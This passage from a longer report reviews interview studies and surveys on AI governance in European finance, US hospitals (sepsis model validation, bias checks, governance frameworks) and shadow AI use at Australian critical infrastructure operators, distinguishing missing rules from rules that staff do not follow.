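A firm can fail to manage an AI risk because its framework has no rule for it, or because nobody follows the rule it has. Policy writers can add a missing rule, but when staff don't follow an existing one, the firm has to find out why. If they don't have time to follow it, adding another rule won't help.

Suppose a bank has 40 AI tools and a policy that every model must have a named owner. The policy's definition of a model leaves out 25 of the tools, which came bundled with office software. Nine of the other 15 have an owner. If the bank enforces the policy perfectly, the remaining six will get owners and an auditor who checks against the policy will report full compliance, but 25 tools will still have nobody responsible for them. If the bank instead widens the definition to include all 40 tools and staff comply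 at the same rate of 60%, 24 tools will have an owner and 16 won't. The bank has to both widen the definition and fully enforce the policy for every tool to have an owner.

McGee's interviewees mostly described missing rules, such as the lack of any metric for AI risk. In two interview studies from 2025, each with fifteen participants, researchers asked more broadly about obstacles, and some answers concerned existing rules. Neither research team set out to distinguish missing rules from problems with existing ones or read the firms' written policies, so the diagnoses below are inferences from participants' accounts.

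### Fifteen people in European finance

Skouloudis and Venkatraman (2025), in *Scratching the Surface of Responsible AI in Financial Services*, investigated why principles of responsible AI, such as fairness and accountability, often fail to become routine. They used a contact list and professional networking sites to recruit people with key roles in responsible AI at firms that used generative AI. Eight worked in the UK, three in the Netherlands and the rest in France, Germany and Switzerland, with one post split between the UK and Germany. Their employers included insurers, banks, pension funds and a stock exchange. Four held security posts, and one was a risk and compliance officer, a role absent from McGee's sample.

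The interviews lasted 45 to 90 minutes and followed a guide of 31 main questions. Four participants declined to be recorded, so the researchers took detailed notes. They let participants check the transcripts and findings. They report that no new themes came up in the last few interviews. They probably held the interviews between September 2024, when they received ethical approval, and May 2025, when they submitted the paper.

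Skouloudis and Venkatraman conclude that human and operational barriers dominate the challenges practitioners face. Their design can't support that conclusion, because they devoted half of the interview time to non-technical barriers and how to overcome them, and asked participants to name such barriers directly. Even so, six of the fifteen participants gave security or safety as their highest priority, and much of that work is technical. The study is better evidence of what the non-technical barriers are than of how they compare with technical ones.

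### The nine barriers

| Barrier | Example from the interviews | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear accountability | A Dutch organisation blocked Microsoft's generative AI tools, which often arrived switched on, and spent six months assessing them | Missing rule |
| Unintended consequences | All three Dutch participants recalled a government algorithm that wrongly labelled people as benefit fraudsters | Missing rule |
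| Fairness and inclusion | One participant concluded that a tool would need as many Norwegian texts as English ones to work equally well | Missing rule |
| Old processes | A small insurer had neither labelled its data nor written guidance on AI's access to it | Both |
| Conflicting priorities | A UK institution took 12 months to roll out Microsoft's Copilot assistant after deciding to do so | Both |
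| Environmental cost | Business units separately built much the same AI service | Unclear |
| The human factor | Most staff already know why responsible AI matters, one officer said, but it is hard to make them care | Rule not carried out |
| Life after launch | Firms had to work out who gets a licence, which unit pays and what happens when staff leave | Missing rule |
| Budgets | The share of budget for responsible AI ranged from 2% to 50% | Rule not carried out |

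Seven participants described accountability as especially hard, and five of them raised it before the interviewer did. The gap seems widest where a supplier is involved. A bank's rule that a model's owner approves every change works only if the owner hears about changes beforehand. The head of AI at a trading platform pointed out that when a vendor alters its privacy model, the firm cannot update all its own models "in 10 s". Besides an internal policy, the firm needs a contract that requires notice of changes and keeps new features off until the firm has reviewed them, but a small customer may struggle to get one.

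Unintended consequences are difficult to manage because firms cannot write a control for every harm in advance. An AI governance officer at an investment bank said it was hard to build safeguards quickly enough as new risks appeared. A procedure for reacting to new harms is probably missing, and the adapting firms in McGee's study also wanted one. One Dutch pension fund had responded to the benefits scandal by keeping AI out of its decision engines. A ban like this is simple to enforce, but the firm gives up any benefit the system might have brought.

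Fairness is a clearer case of a missing rule. The same governance officer called it context-dependent and potentially subjective. If a model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 50% from another, a validator told only to ensure fairness cannot judge whether the gap is acceptable until the firm chooses a measure and a limit. Skouloudis and Venkatraman also put staff access to AI tools under fairness, because one insurance director worried that employees without a licence would feel less valued. That is a reasonable concern for a manager, but a limit on bias in lending would not address it.

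The barrier of conflicting priorities shows how a rule that some people follow faithfully can lead others to break it. Five participants put innovation first and ten put governance first. At a Dutch fintech company, everyone had Copilot, and managers received notifications to encourage teams that seldom used it. The risk officer at a Dutch pension fund called approval within eight weeks "lucky and fast", because some trials took up to half a year to pass through data, privacy, security and legal teams. An engineer at a Dutch pension fund expected staff to start using tools without permission, then ask for a waiver because they had already invested time and money. This is shadow AI, which staff use for work without the organisation's approval or knowledge. Stricter enforcement would probably lengthen the queue. A shorter route for low-risk tools might help more, but it would need a new rule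 about which tools qualify.

The same engineer described how staff had followed a rule without achieving its purpose. Developers wanted real data for AI trials, but the privacy officer refused. The trials went ahead on dummy data that gave very different results, though the firm could still truthfully record that it had tested the system.

Thirteen participants raised problems with people, including scarce skills and indifference. Almost all the firms already had policies and guidelines, so this is the study's best evidence of rules that staff do not carry out. A security officer at a retail bank said it was easy to produce guidelines but hard to persuade people that they were right. Obwegeser, Peškova and colleagues (2026), in *Digital responsibility as responsible organizing*, likewise argue that many failures of digital ethics come from weak organising rather than ignorance of principles.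 Their article is conceptual, so it does not measure what proportion of failures have this cause. The weaknesses they list include both incentives that favour speed over scrutiny, which lead people to skip existing rules, and unclear decision rights, which mean that a rule is missing.

Money affects both problems. The data officer at a UK insurer estimated that taking a single use of AI from a successful trial to full scale cost £50,000 to £70,000. At that price, a small firm with several uses might economise on checks that its policy requires. Participants had little confidence that they were spending the right amount. Some held back from building elaborate controls for generative AI in case adoption stalled.

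Eight participants raised environmental impact, but the interviews don't make its cause clear. Business units that duplicate each other's work may have no duty to check what already exists, or they may have one and ignore it.

### Why generative AI worried them more

Seven participants said their firms had mature governance for older machine learning. At the stock exchange, this governance had developed over 10 to 15 years of using the technology. Everyone was thinking about generative AI, and seven participants described it as the harder or bigger concern.

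Their reasons vary in quality. The stock exchange's security officer noted that these systems handle text, voice and images, which gives attackers more ways in. An insurance director worried that generative AI "learns from itself", but the products firms were buying at the time generally did not learn from their own use. They changed when the supplier released a new version, so the relevant control is to retest them at each release.

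A firm can govern a system that gives different answers to the same question, although the head of AI at the trading platform argued that nobody can. It can ask a language model the same questions many times and count the errors, just as banks manage lending by measuring how many borrowers default, even though they cannot predict which ones will. The difficulty is the work needed to find out which answers were wrong, as with the call summaries in the previous section.

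Four participants said that other kinds of AI carry similar risks. The interview guide also included a question on whether the barriers were the same for AI and generative AI or "considerably different", which invited a contrast. Some of the worry may reflect how recently firms had started using the technology. If so, firms had not yet had time to write the missing rules.

### Fifteen people, mostly in technology companies

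McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, asked a different group about trustworthy AI, the EU's term for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. They invited people from their own professional networks in Ireland and the UK to one-hour structured interviews. All the participants' employers used AI in their core business. Seven participants worked for companies that sell software as an online service and two for social media companies. Nine worked in IT, cybersecurity or data analytics, and the others in areas such as marketing, customer support and product design. None of them were in-house lawyers, machine learning engineers or risk managers.

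The interview guide covered data, the EU's seven principles for trustworthy AI, and compliance with standards. Interviewers repeatedly asked whether participants had concerns. For example, all fifteen mentioned problems with the accuracy of data, but interviewers had asked each of them about data quality. High counts in this study are therefore weak evidence of how serious a problem is.

Thirteen participants said companies were rushing to implement AI without proper attention to risk. Some firms had hastily built models that failed because the builders misunderstood the data. One participant's employer was introducing AI without teaching staff about its risks. Governance tended to come afterwards. Participants described "band-aid" fixes that met the compliance department's minimum requirements, and AI councils that companies set up after they had started using AI. Companies with no required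 review before launch need to create one, and those that skip their review under pressure need someone who can delay the launch.

Ten participants wanted clearer lines of responsibility. Some departments thought another department should handle AI compliance, partly because they saw the paperwork as a distraction from their real work. Ten also said they had to trust that suppliers were compliant without being able to verify it. One explained that even after visiting a data centre, a customer still has to trust that it is secure. These findings match the accountability barrier in the finance study. The agreement between the two studies is useful because they cover different industries, although both teams recruited largely through people they knew.

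Eight participants complained of a lack of tools for assessing AI. Several criticised ISO 27001, an information security management standard, as unsuited to AI. They said that certification describes a company at one moment, and that the standard does not address threats specific to AI, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from. If they are right about the threats, the standard is missing a rule. But research that McCormack and colleagues cite describes ISO 27001 as requiring continuous monitoring and improvement, so the complaint about a single moment may have more to do with how companies and auditors apply the standard.

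Participants gave reasons to suspect the latter. Staff bonuses could depend on achieving certification, and some auditors discussed their findings with the company before officially recording them. Since the company pays the auditor, both have an interest in a pass. Only two of the fifteen participants mentioned financial pressure on auditors, which justifies an investigation but does not show that such pressure is common. Three participants, including one of those two, thought existing security measures were adequate for at least part of their AI.

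A senior data analyst whose job included setting prices had to show executives several versions of a model with different trade-offs between bias and accuracy, and the executives chose with revenue targets in mind. If the company had set no limit on bias, the executives broke no rule. Training would not change the result, because everyone involved already understood the trade-off. The company needs a limit, but the people who could set one have a financial reason not to.

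### Comparing the answers with the EU AI Act

McCormack and colleagues compare what participants said with the EU AI Act and find that industry has not absorbed its rule on accountability. The Act places primary responsibility on the provider, yet participants disagreed about who answers for a system built from several companies' parts. Five expressed confusion about what the Act would mean for them. The high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so companies are poorly prepared but not yet in breach.

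The authors also identify gaps in the Act itself, two of which are doubtful. They write that its security provisions should include continuous evaluation and not rely solely on documentation and assessment before deployment, but Article 9 already requires risk management throughout a system's life. They also say that the Act does not specify the qualifications of human overseers, but Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, though it leaves the organisations to judge what is necessary. Guidance and enforcement would probably do more than new law to address both problems.

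Other gaps look more like missing rules. The authors read the Act as having no specific provisions on generating synthetic data (artificial data that companies use to train models) and no binding sustainability requirements. Two participants wanted companies to have mandatory AI oversight roles. One comparison was with the data protection officer that EU privacy law requires some organisations to appoint.

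### Remedies that nobody has tested

Skouloudis and Venkatraman propose corporate digital responsibility as a remedy for all nine barriers. *Corporate digital responsibility*, by Lobschat, Mueller and colleagues, defines it as the shared values and norms that guide how an organisation creates, operates, assesses and refines its digital technology and data. This conceptual paper introduces the idea but does not measure its effects.

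Three of the fifteen finance participants had experience of the approach. According to Skouloudis and Venkatraman, these three took a more human-centred view than the others, talked about building consensus and allowed "no margin for error". The strategy officer of a German ethical bank said the approach had helped identify unintended effects of AI, such as job losses. But checking every principle of responsible AI against it took a long time and could slow innovation.

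This contrast is hard to attribute to the approach itself. One of the three worked for an ethical bank and another was responsible for sustainability at an insurer, so they may well have held such views anyway. The third worked for a company that provides AI services. Two of them also wanted finance to adopt some of Silicon Valley's attitude to innovation, which is hard to reconcile with having no margin for error.

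The paper matches each barrier to a principle of corporate digital responsibility and a practice, such as a named owner for every model, a carbon budget for AI or scheduled reviews after launch. Participants described some of these practices, and the paper derives others from related statements. Nobody adopted the set and measured the results, so the paper's reference to the "demonstrated value" of such frameworks is unjustified. Naming an owner is a sensible response to a missing rule, but a bank can do that under ordinary model risk management. Shared values seem most likely to help where staff ignore rules they already have. To test that, researchers would have to compare how often staff followed the rules before and after a firm adopted the approach, and this study has no such data.

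Research elsewhere does not fill the gap. *Balancing Ethics and Earnings* (2025) reports, from a survey of 299 bank employees in Jordan, that corporate digital responsibility improves bank performance. The same employees rated both, and someone who likes their employer may rate it highly on each. A customer survey gave similar results, but neither survey measured whether banks had fewer problems with AI. Fadare and Wang (2026), in *Corporate Digital Responsibility Disclosure and Firm Value*, are still developing a dictionary to measure corporate digital responsibility from company disclosures. Even a good dictionary would capture what companies write, which can differ from what their staff do.

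McCormack and colleagues offer a checklist instead, and they have not tested it either. It recommends documented roles where responsibility is unclear, regular audits where suppliers are unverified, and mandatory risk assessments where deployment is rushed. Making assessments mandatory would help a company that does not already require them. Where managers already skip the assessment to meet a deadline, it would change little unless someone also had the authority to delay or stop a deployment, which Obwegeser and colleagues count among the practical mechanisms of responsibility.

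## How hospitals review and oversee AI tools

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI software for reading scans as a medical device before it goes on sale. A hospital that buys this software can therefore often start from someone else's test, whereas a bank that builds a credit model relies on its own validators for the first independent test. By the end of 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI governance in US hospitals (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026).

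### What device regulation leaves to the hospital

An authorised device can still fail in a particular hospital. Conteh and colleagues cite AI radiology systems that performed much worse at hospitals whose patients differed from those in the training data. Stanford Medicine (2025) reports that most hospital AI has no FDA clearance, and researchers have tested few of the cleared systems to see whether they improve patients' health.

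Other US agencies each cover part of what remains. One requires transparency about predictive tools in health record systems, another influences hospitals through payment rules, and a third polices deceptive claims about AI. No single body has authority over a tool's whole life cycle. Hospitals also have less practice than banks at filling such gaps themselves. US bank supervisors issued guidance on model risk in 2011, while Duke-Margolis (2024), a health policy institute at Duke University, still called AI governance a relatively new concept for health systems.

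Device regulation is traditionally based on a fixed design, so a developer that changes how a device functions has to apply for authorisation again. *Regulatory and Policy Landscape* explains that FDA guidance from December 2024 lets developers of adaptive AI get future changes authorised in advance. They specify which changes they may make, what performance the new version must reach and how they will monitor for unintended effects. A hospital can therefore own a properly authorised device that behaves differently from when the hospital's committee approved it.

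Hospitals have one advantage over banks: their safety reporting concerns harm to patients, while a bank's risk register mainly records losses to the bank. In 2025 guidance cited by Duke-Margolis (2026), the Coalition for Health AI and the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, treat unsafe AI recommendations, failing performance and near misses as patient-safety events. Reports of near misses let a hospital find a fault before it hurts anyone. But staff can report only what they notice. If a model fails to flag a patient who then dies of an infection, they may record the death without realising that a tool should have warned them.

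### Four groups of interviewees

| Setting | Date | Participants | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Minnesota health systems | September 2025 | Ten leaders in health IT, AI and data analytics | Suppliers often gave too little information to judge a tool |
| A Melbourne hospital group, plus outside experts | Completed by March 2025 | 43 hospital staff and experts | Support for central governance and for review that depends on risk |
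| One US health system | March to April 2024 | Three executives, six risk, compliance and legal leaders, four data developers, five clinicians, five patients | Demand for human oversight and for a suitable review of low-risk tools |
| 13 US academic medical centres | October 2022 to January 2023 | 17 informatics, data and AI leaders | Governance ranged from formal committees to one person's judgement |

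Paige Nong, a health policy researcher at the University of Minnesota, worked on both the newest and the oldest of these studies. Nong, Schulte and colleagues (2026), in *MN-AIR (Minnesota AI and Informatics Resource) Hub*, report on a single group session at a conference. People in a group can influence each other's answers, and the short abstract doesn't give the number of leaders who held each view. The participants used AI mainly for documentation and operations, and rarely for clinical purposes. They valued NIST's AI framework and FDA guidance on software, among other resources, but they also asked for "actionable governance guidelines", which suggests that the frameworks had not told them enough about what to do.

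The Australian study is the largest. Freeman, Wang and colleagues (2025) planned to interview 50 to 60 people, drawing on board members, clinicians, lawyers and risk staff from the hospital group, as well as national and international experts. They had interviewed 43 when they published their plan, *Developing an AI Governance Framework for Safe and Responsible AI*. A summary of interviews by Freeman lists fragmented data systems, privacy and bias as the main worries, and recommends central governance structures and several tiers of risk management.

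According to *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)*, the interviewers at the US health system were also developing the framework they asked about. Each interview lasted about 30 minutes. The interviewers chose the interviewees themselves, who may therefore have been sympathetic to the framework. However, six of the 23 interviewees worked in risk, compliance or law, whereas McGee's finance study included nobody from a risk team.

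Nong's earlier study, *Equity and AI Governance at Academic Medical Centers* (2024), had the most careful design. She and her colleagues drew a random sample of ten health systems from each of four US regions, then added others that informatics experts suggested. Only 13 centres took part, so the final group was not random. Two researchers coded the interviews. The team asked about inequity last, to see who would raise it unprompted. The Irish and UK study of trustworthy AI did not take this precaution.

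*Academic medical centers grapple with AI governance* (Becker's Hospital Review) summarises a second article from the same interviews, which divides the centres into three types. Some had thorough procedures for reviewing AI. Others were adapting their existing procedures for health records or for software that advises clinicians, much as four of McGee's firms adapted their risk frameworks. At the rest, one person decided whether to use a model, and there were no consistent requirements for evaluating it. Academic centres have more specialists than most hospitals, so this arrangement is probably at least as common elsewhere.

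### A sepsis model from request to monitoring

Hospitals use prediction models for early detection of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. No study in this group follows one such model from start to finish, but practices at several health systems can be combined into a plausible path. Suppose the emergency doctors at a hospital ask to switch on the sepsis model that comes with its electronic health record system, the usual source of such tools. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 80% of US hospitals with predictive AI used some from the developer of their record system.

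The request goes first to a group that decides how much review it needs. Fairview Health Services in Minnesota has an intake group and an implementation group under its AI oversight committee, according to the Minnesota Department of Health's *Summary* (2026). *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* describes a committee at UW Health, in Wisconsin, that reviews models that affect clinical care, including those that allocate beds. The committee doesn't review purely financial models, such as one that predicts whether a patient will pay. It may also exclude an FDA-approved device if the hospital can't modify it and its performance is already well known. The sepsis model affects care, so it goes to the committee.

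The committee then asks the supplier for evidence. One participant in Nong's earlier study asked developers how well a model performed for different racial groups and why they had included particular variables. The Minnesota leaders also vetted suppliers, but often could not get enough information to make an informed decision. A large customer can drop a supplier. When the supplier of an AI note-taking tool could not meet CommonSpirit Health's terms on patient data, the hospital chain dropped it, its chief information officer says in AHA's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026). This is harder when the model is part of the record system that the whole hospital runs on.

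Even an honest and complete report from the supplier would not be enough, because a model's results depend on the patients. Suppose a model catches 80% of sepsis cases and raises a false alarm for 10% of patients without sepsis. If 5% of the 10,000 patients in the supplier's test had sepsis, the model found 400 of the 500 cases and raised 950 false alarms, or about 3.4 alerts for each case found. Among 10,000 patients at a hospital where only 2% have sepsis, the same model would find 160 of 200 cases and raise 980 false alarms. The hospital would get about 7.1 alerts for each case found, roughly twice as many as in the supplier's test, even though the model's detection and false-alarm rates were the same.

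UW Health requires AI tools to be tested on its own patient data and looks at measures such as how many patients staff must examine for each case they detect. Hospitals can run such a test silently, with the model making predictions that clinicians do not see. Skipping the test can be dangerous, because staff who get too many false alarms learn to ignore alerts. Conteh and colleagues cite sepsis tools that had too little outside validation and made clinicians less responsive to patients who were getting worse.

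If the model passes, the committee has to decide how staff should respond to an alert. For instance, a nurse might take a blood sample and a doctor review the patient within the hour. UW Health wants to tie every model's output to an intervention where possible, because a prediction cannot help a patient unless someone acts on it.

A hospital's predictive model is harder to monitor than a bank's credit model. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower defaulted, but if a doctor treats a patient after a correct alert and sepsis never develops, the record shows an alert with no sepsis. A successful model can therefore appear to get worse after launch. One participant in Nong's earlier study recommended a simple review. Hospitals would check whether a sample of alerts led to the intended result, ask clinicians what they think, and periodically decide whether to keep the model. The supplier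 did not require its customers to do any of this.

The Minnesota leaders still counted monitoring among their main concerns and wanted dashboards showing how models perform. They also worried that clinicians would lose skills. A doctor who has stopped looking for early signs of sepsis is less likely to notice when the model misses them, so relying on the tool can gradually weaken the human check on it.

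### Why small hospitals struggle to test models

At one academic centre, testing AI tools took about half of a statistician's time and part of two colleagues' time, according to a participant who called funding the hardest part. The same participant had heard a presentation about a community hospital that used its supplier's tools "straight out of the box", with no local evaluation, and found this a little scary. Several other participants also worried that smaller hospitals could not afford to test the tools they bought.

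This evidence is second-hand, since Nong's earlier study included no small community hospitals, but national figures are consistent with it. According to Healthcare Dive's report on a *Health Affairs* analysis of 2023 survey data, hospitals with high operating margins and those in larger systems were more likely to test models locally. Small hospitals also use less AI. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI in their record system, compared with 86% of those in multi-hospital systems, according to Chang and colleagues.

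Money would not entirely solve the problem, because a small hospital may have too few cases to measure a model's performance precisely. Suppose a rural hospital admits 1,000 patients a year and 20 of them develop sepsis. If the model catches 16, its estimated detection rate is 80%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%. After a year of testing, the hospital would not know whether the model misses 6% of sepsis cases or 44%. If four of the 20 patients belonged to a minority group, the hospital would learn almost nothing about whether the model worked as well for them.

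Small hospitals would therefore do better to pool their data or use results from similar hospitals. Larger ones already cooperate. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports a test of a supplier's model at four large US health systems, one of which contributed data from a hospital that mainly serves poorer patients. A rural hospital would still have to check whether its patients resemble any of these groups.

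### How many hospitals check for bias

Chang and colleagues analysed responses from 2023 and 2024 to the American Hospital Association's annual survey of hospitals' information technology. The figures below cover hospitals that used predictive AI (1,587 in the 2024 sample).

| Check | All or most models, 2023 | Any models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | Any models, 2024 | "Don't know", 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
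| Accuracy | 63% | 80% | 71% | 82% | 15% |
| Bias | 44% | 73% | 57% | 74% | 21% |
| Monitoring or evaluation after launch | Not asked | Not asked | 58% | 79% | 18% |

The *Health Affairs* analysis led to reports that fewer than half of hospitals tested their AI for bias. Its 44% figure matches the share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models in 2023, so it probably excludes another 29% that checked some or a few. The share of hospitals checking any models for bias had barely risen by 2024, but the hospitals that did check were covering more of their models.

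The survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer. A fifth of these respondents did not know whether anyone checked for bias, and only about 5% said that nobody did. Some of the hospitals where the respondent did not know may well run checks, but a hospital whose chief information officer is unaware of them is unlikely to have a complete inventory of its models and their test results.

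About half of the hospitals that received the 2024 survey answered it. The researchers weighted the results to correct for differences such as size and region, but they could not correct for any tendency of better-organised hospitals to reply more often, so the true shares may be lower.

Chang and colleagues also asked who was accountable for evaluating predictive AI. In 2024, 66% of hospitals named a dedicated committee or task force, 60% named department leaders, and 74% named more than one group. They compare this to the three lines of defence in finance, but the comparison is weak because several groups can share a task without any of them being independent of the people who wanted the tool. The answers they report do not include internal audit.

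### Passing a bias test and still harming patients

Hospitals can mean very different things by a check for bias. Nine of the 13 academic centres in Nong's earlier study raised concerns about equity or bias, but only four made either a priority in governing AI, and that priority usually depended on one person's interest. Most participants who discussed the subject thought of bias as a property of the model and would look for it in the training data or in the model's accuracy for different groups.

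One participant explained why that may not be enough. The centre was considering a model that predicts which patients will miss an appointment, so that the clinic can double-book their slots. Patients who use wheelchairs or have no transport are among the most likely to miss appointments, so they are also more likely to find their slot double-booked when they do turn up.

A standard test could miss this. Suppose 40 of 100 patients without a car miss their appointments, compared with 10 of 100 patients with one, and the model predicts both rates perfectly. A validator who checks accuracy by group finds no bias. The clinic then double-books every slot with a predicted absence rate above 30%. The 60 patients without a car who attend have to compete for their slots, while none of the patients with a car are double-booked. To prevent this, the committee has to review what the clinic will do with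 the predictions. The clinic could instead use the same model to offer a lift to patients without a car.

Scheduling and billing were the fastest-growing uses of predictive AI in the national survey, though a scheduling tool may look too administrative to need a clinical review. Among hospitals using predictive AI, the share applying it to scheduling rose from 51% in 2023 to 67% in 2024, and the share applying it to billing rose from 36% to 61%. The Minnesota leaders also said that AI now appears in so many IT products that they struggle to decide which ones their governance should cover.

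### Nineteen frameworks and very few instructions

Hospitals have many documents on AI governance to choose from. In *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues (2026) searched for governance frameworks written for health systems. They included 19 frameworks, of which 11 came from a search that retrieved 10,175 database records and eight came from websites and reference lists. Only eight of the 19 were for individual organisations, and the others addressed local, national or international bodies.

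The reviewers scored each of the 19 frameworks from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Seventeen scored 3 or less for implementability, which covers matters such as the resources needed and the likely obstacles. Fourteen included an instruction to identify the need or problem that an AI tool should address, but none supplied a method for doing so. Eighteen included validation and 16 included monitoring, but only nine covered how a tool would fit into clinical work and only six covered data quality. Responsibilities varied so much between frameworks that the reviewers gave up trying to combine them into a single account. These findings support the complaint that hospitals are given principles but not the procedures for applying them.

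A framework with a low score may still be in use. The one from Duke University's health system scored 2 for implementability, but Duke was already using it to oversee 52 models when its developers described it, according to *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026). The score reflects how well a document would help another hospital do the same. Freeman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that hospitals had tested few frameworks in practice, but neither they nor Alami and colleagues give a number.

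Hussein and colleagues reviewed a broader set of documents and concluded that many assume the staff and budget of a large academic hospital. (Their abstract gives the total as 35 frameworks, while their results describe 29 articles.) They responded with a maturity model, a scale on which an organisation can place itself. It has five levels, from ad hoc to leading, and covers seven areas:

- organisational structure
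- defining the problem
- developing and training algorithms
- evaluating and selecting outside products
- validating models for the hospital's own patients
- deployment
- monitoring

A small hospital can use the scale to choose a realistic target instead of copying Duke. But the scale is based on what published frameworks recommend, so a hospital at level 4 follows more of those recommendations than one at level 2. Finding out whether patients are any safer at the level 4 hospital would require data on errors and harm.

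The few trials of frameworks have a similar limit. *Establishing organizational AI governance in healthcare* reports that interviews and workshops in a Canadian health system new to AI led to new policies and a governance committee. This is good evidence that an organisation can put a framework into practice, but finding out whether the committee stops bad tools would require a record of its decisions.

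The Australian team planned a closer test, in which staff would apply a draft framework to three to five real AI tools while thinking aloud. The team would judge the framework by its perceived usability, completeness and relevance, and by whether staff accepted it. An abstract that matches this design, on the website *BMJ Review* (2026), reports that the finished framework was usable and describes its review checklist and tiers of oversight suited to an organisation's digital maturity. A tougher test would give reviewers a mix of sound tools and several with known faults, and count how many of the faulty ones they approved.

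## Unapproved AI use in critical infrastructure

A hospital committee cannot review shadow AI, the tools that staff use without approval, because nobody brings those tools to it. Shadow AI is especially concerning in organisations that run power grids, water supplies and telephone networks, because their staff handle documents that could show an attacker how an essential service works.

### Interviews at 27 Australian operators

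*From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, June 2026) reports what people responsible for AI risk at critical infrastructure organisations knew about unapproved AI use. Researchers from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, interviewed 32 people from 27 organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. Ten of the organisations were in water and sewerage, ten in energy and seven in communications. The researchers recruited interviewees through sector and professional networks. Eighteen interviewees were executives or senior managers, and only one held a post in security and risk.

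The interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes and covered how aware the organisation was of shadow AI, what informal use the interviewee had seen or suspected, what risks that use created, and what the organisation did or wanted to do about it.

Only one organisation reported no shadow AI. Interviewees at the others described it as common, and one guessed that "close to 80 or 90% of people" used it. Staff mostly used public chatbots to draft and summarise documents, look up regulations and write code. The users included administrators with elevated permissions, and one interviewee admitted using a chatbot to prepare a technical report. Several interviewees described leaks, though nobody reported serious harm. Staff had uploaded engineering drawings, spreadsheets, regulatory submissions and, in one case, code that contained personal information.

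Interviewees said staff used unapproved AI because approved tools had arrived late, cost money or did less than the public ones. They rarely blamed recklessness. One organisation still had databases from the 1980s, and another interviewee said five-year planning cycles left no room to adopt new technology. Some staff also took their leaders' enthusiasm for AI as permission to experiment.

AI inside approved software was harder to classify. Suppliers switched on new AI features with little notice, and staff used them to analyse data in ways that nobody had assessed. One interviewee worried that an employee could learn a colleague's salary this way without breaking any access rule. An inventory can therefore list every product an organisation owns and still miss some of the AI in use.

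### A pasted document in the risk cycle

Suppose an engineer at a water utility has to rewrite the maintenance procedure for a pumping station by Friday, and pastes the old procedure, the pump settings and notes from the drawings into a free chatbot account.

The utility identifies AI risks by checking its list of approved systems. The chatbot is not on that list, so it isn't on the risk register and nobody assesses it. Even if somebody did, they might well rate the risk too low. Several of the Australian interviewees judged leaks by whether they involved customer data, and pump settings contain none, even though they would be useful to a saboteur.

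A risk that is missing from the risk register has no owner to choose a response. The utility may log what staff enter into its approved AI tool and have a contract that stops the supplier from training on it, but neither protection covers the engineer's personal account. Monitoring might detect the upload if the engineer used a work laptop and somebody had written a rule to recognise pump settings. If the engineer photographed the screen with a phone and uploaded the picture from there, the utility would have no record of it.

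A second risk is that the chatbot gets a pressure limit wrong, the engineer does not notice, and the error enters an official procedure in an approved document system. An investigator might find the wrong number a year later but no record that AI produced it. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues use the term "assurance erosion" for this gradual loss of an organisation's ability to show what happened and who was responsible.

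The utility could avoid part of the problem by listing the activity instead of the system. An entry such as "staff put operational information into outside AI services" can have an owner, a rough estimate of harm and a set of controls, even if nobody knows which chatbots staff use.

### What the operators do about it

A few organisations blocked all unapproved AI tools. The one that reported no shadow AI had blocked them early and credited the block for this, though an office network block doesn't show whether staff use AI on their phones. Many interviewees thought broad bans would fail or backfire by pushing use onto personal devices, where "we can't see it at all".

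Whether a ban backfires depends on how much use moves to personal phones. Suppose staff make 1,000 risky uploads a month from work laptops and monitoring catches 60% of them, leaving 400 unseen. If the utility blocks the chatbots and 30% of the uploads move to phones, the total and the number unseen both fall to 300. If 50% move, the total halves but the number unseen rises to 500. In both cases the log records no uploads, which makes the ban look more effective than it is. The study gives no figure for how much use moved.

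Bello and Hastings (2026), in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, define prohibition as a written ban with no technical controls. Only technical controls reduce risk in their model, so prohibition leaves risk close to its starting level by definition. This result appears to support the sceptics, but it provides little evidence about an operator that actually blocks the tools.

Providing an approved alternative, usually Microsoft's Copilot, was a more popular strategy. One interviewee expected staff to find their own tools if the organisation didn't provide any. Some organisations restricted public chatbots only after the alternative was available. This seems sensible, but unapproved use continued because some staff still found the public tools better or easier to get.

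Organisations also used monitoring software to detect uploads, often so that managers could ask the staff involved what they needed. One organisation had more than 1,300 alerts in a month. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many alerts were false and how many uploads the software missed. Another interviewee said that such monitoring worked only "to some extent".

Nearly all the organisations relied on training and awareness, which interviewees often considered more effective than technical restrictions, though they offered no measurements to support this. Most of the training dealt with sensitive data and seldom mentioned shadow AI, so an employee could complete it without learning which tools were not allowed.

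Some organisations granted exceptions to people who accepted the risk, but these can go wrong. In a letter to the acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, Senator Grassley (2026) cited a Politico report that the acting director had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. The agency blocks ChatGPT by default but had granted a temporary exception, according to IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal*, so this was not strictly shadow AI. Grassley asked what limits and guidance came with the exception. An exception for a person and a tool is incomplete unless it also specifies what information the person may enter. Australia's Department of Finance bases its rule on the type of information. Its staff may use public chatbots, but only with unofficial or non-sensitive official information, according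 to IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules*.

### Rules that leave the method to the operator

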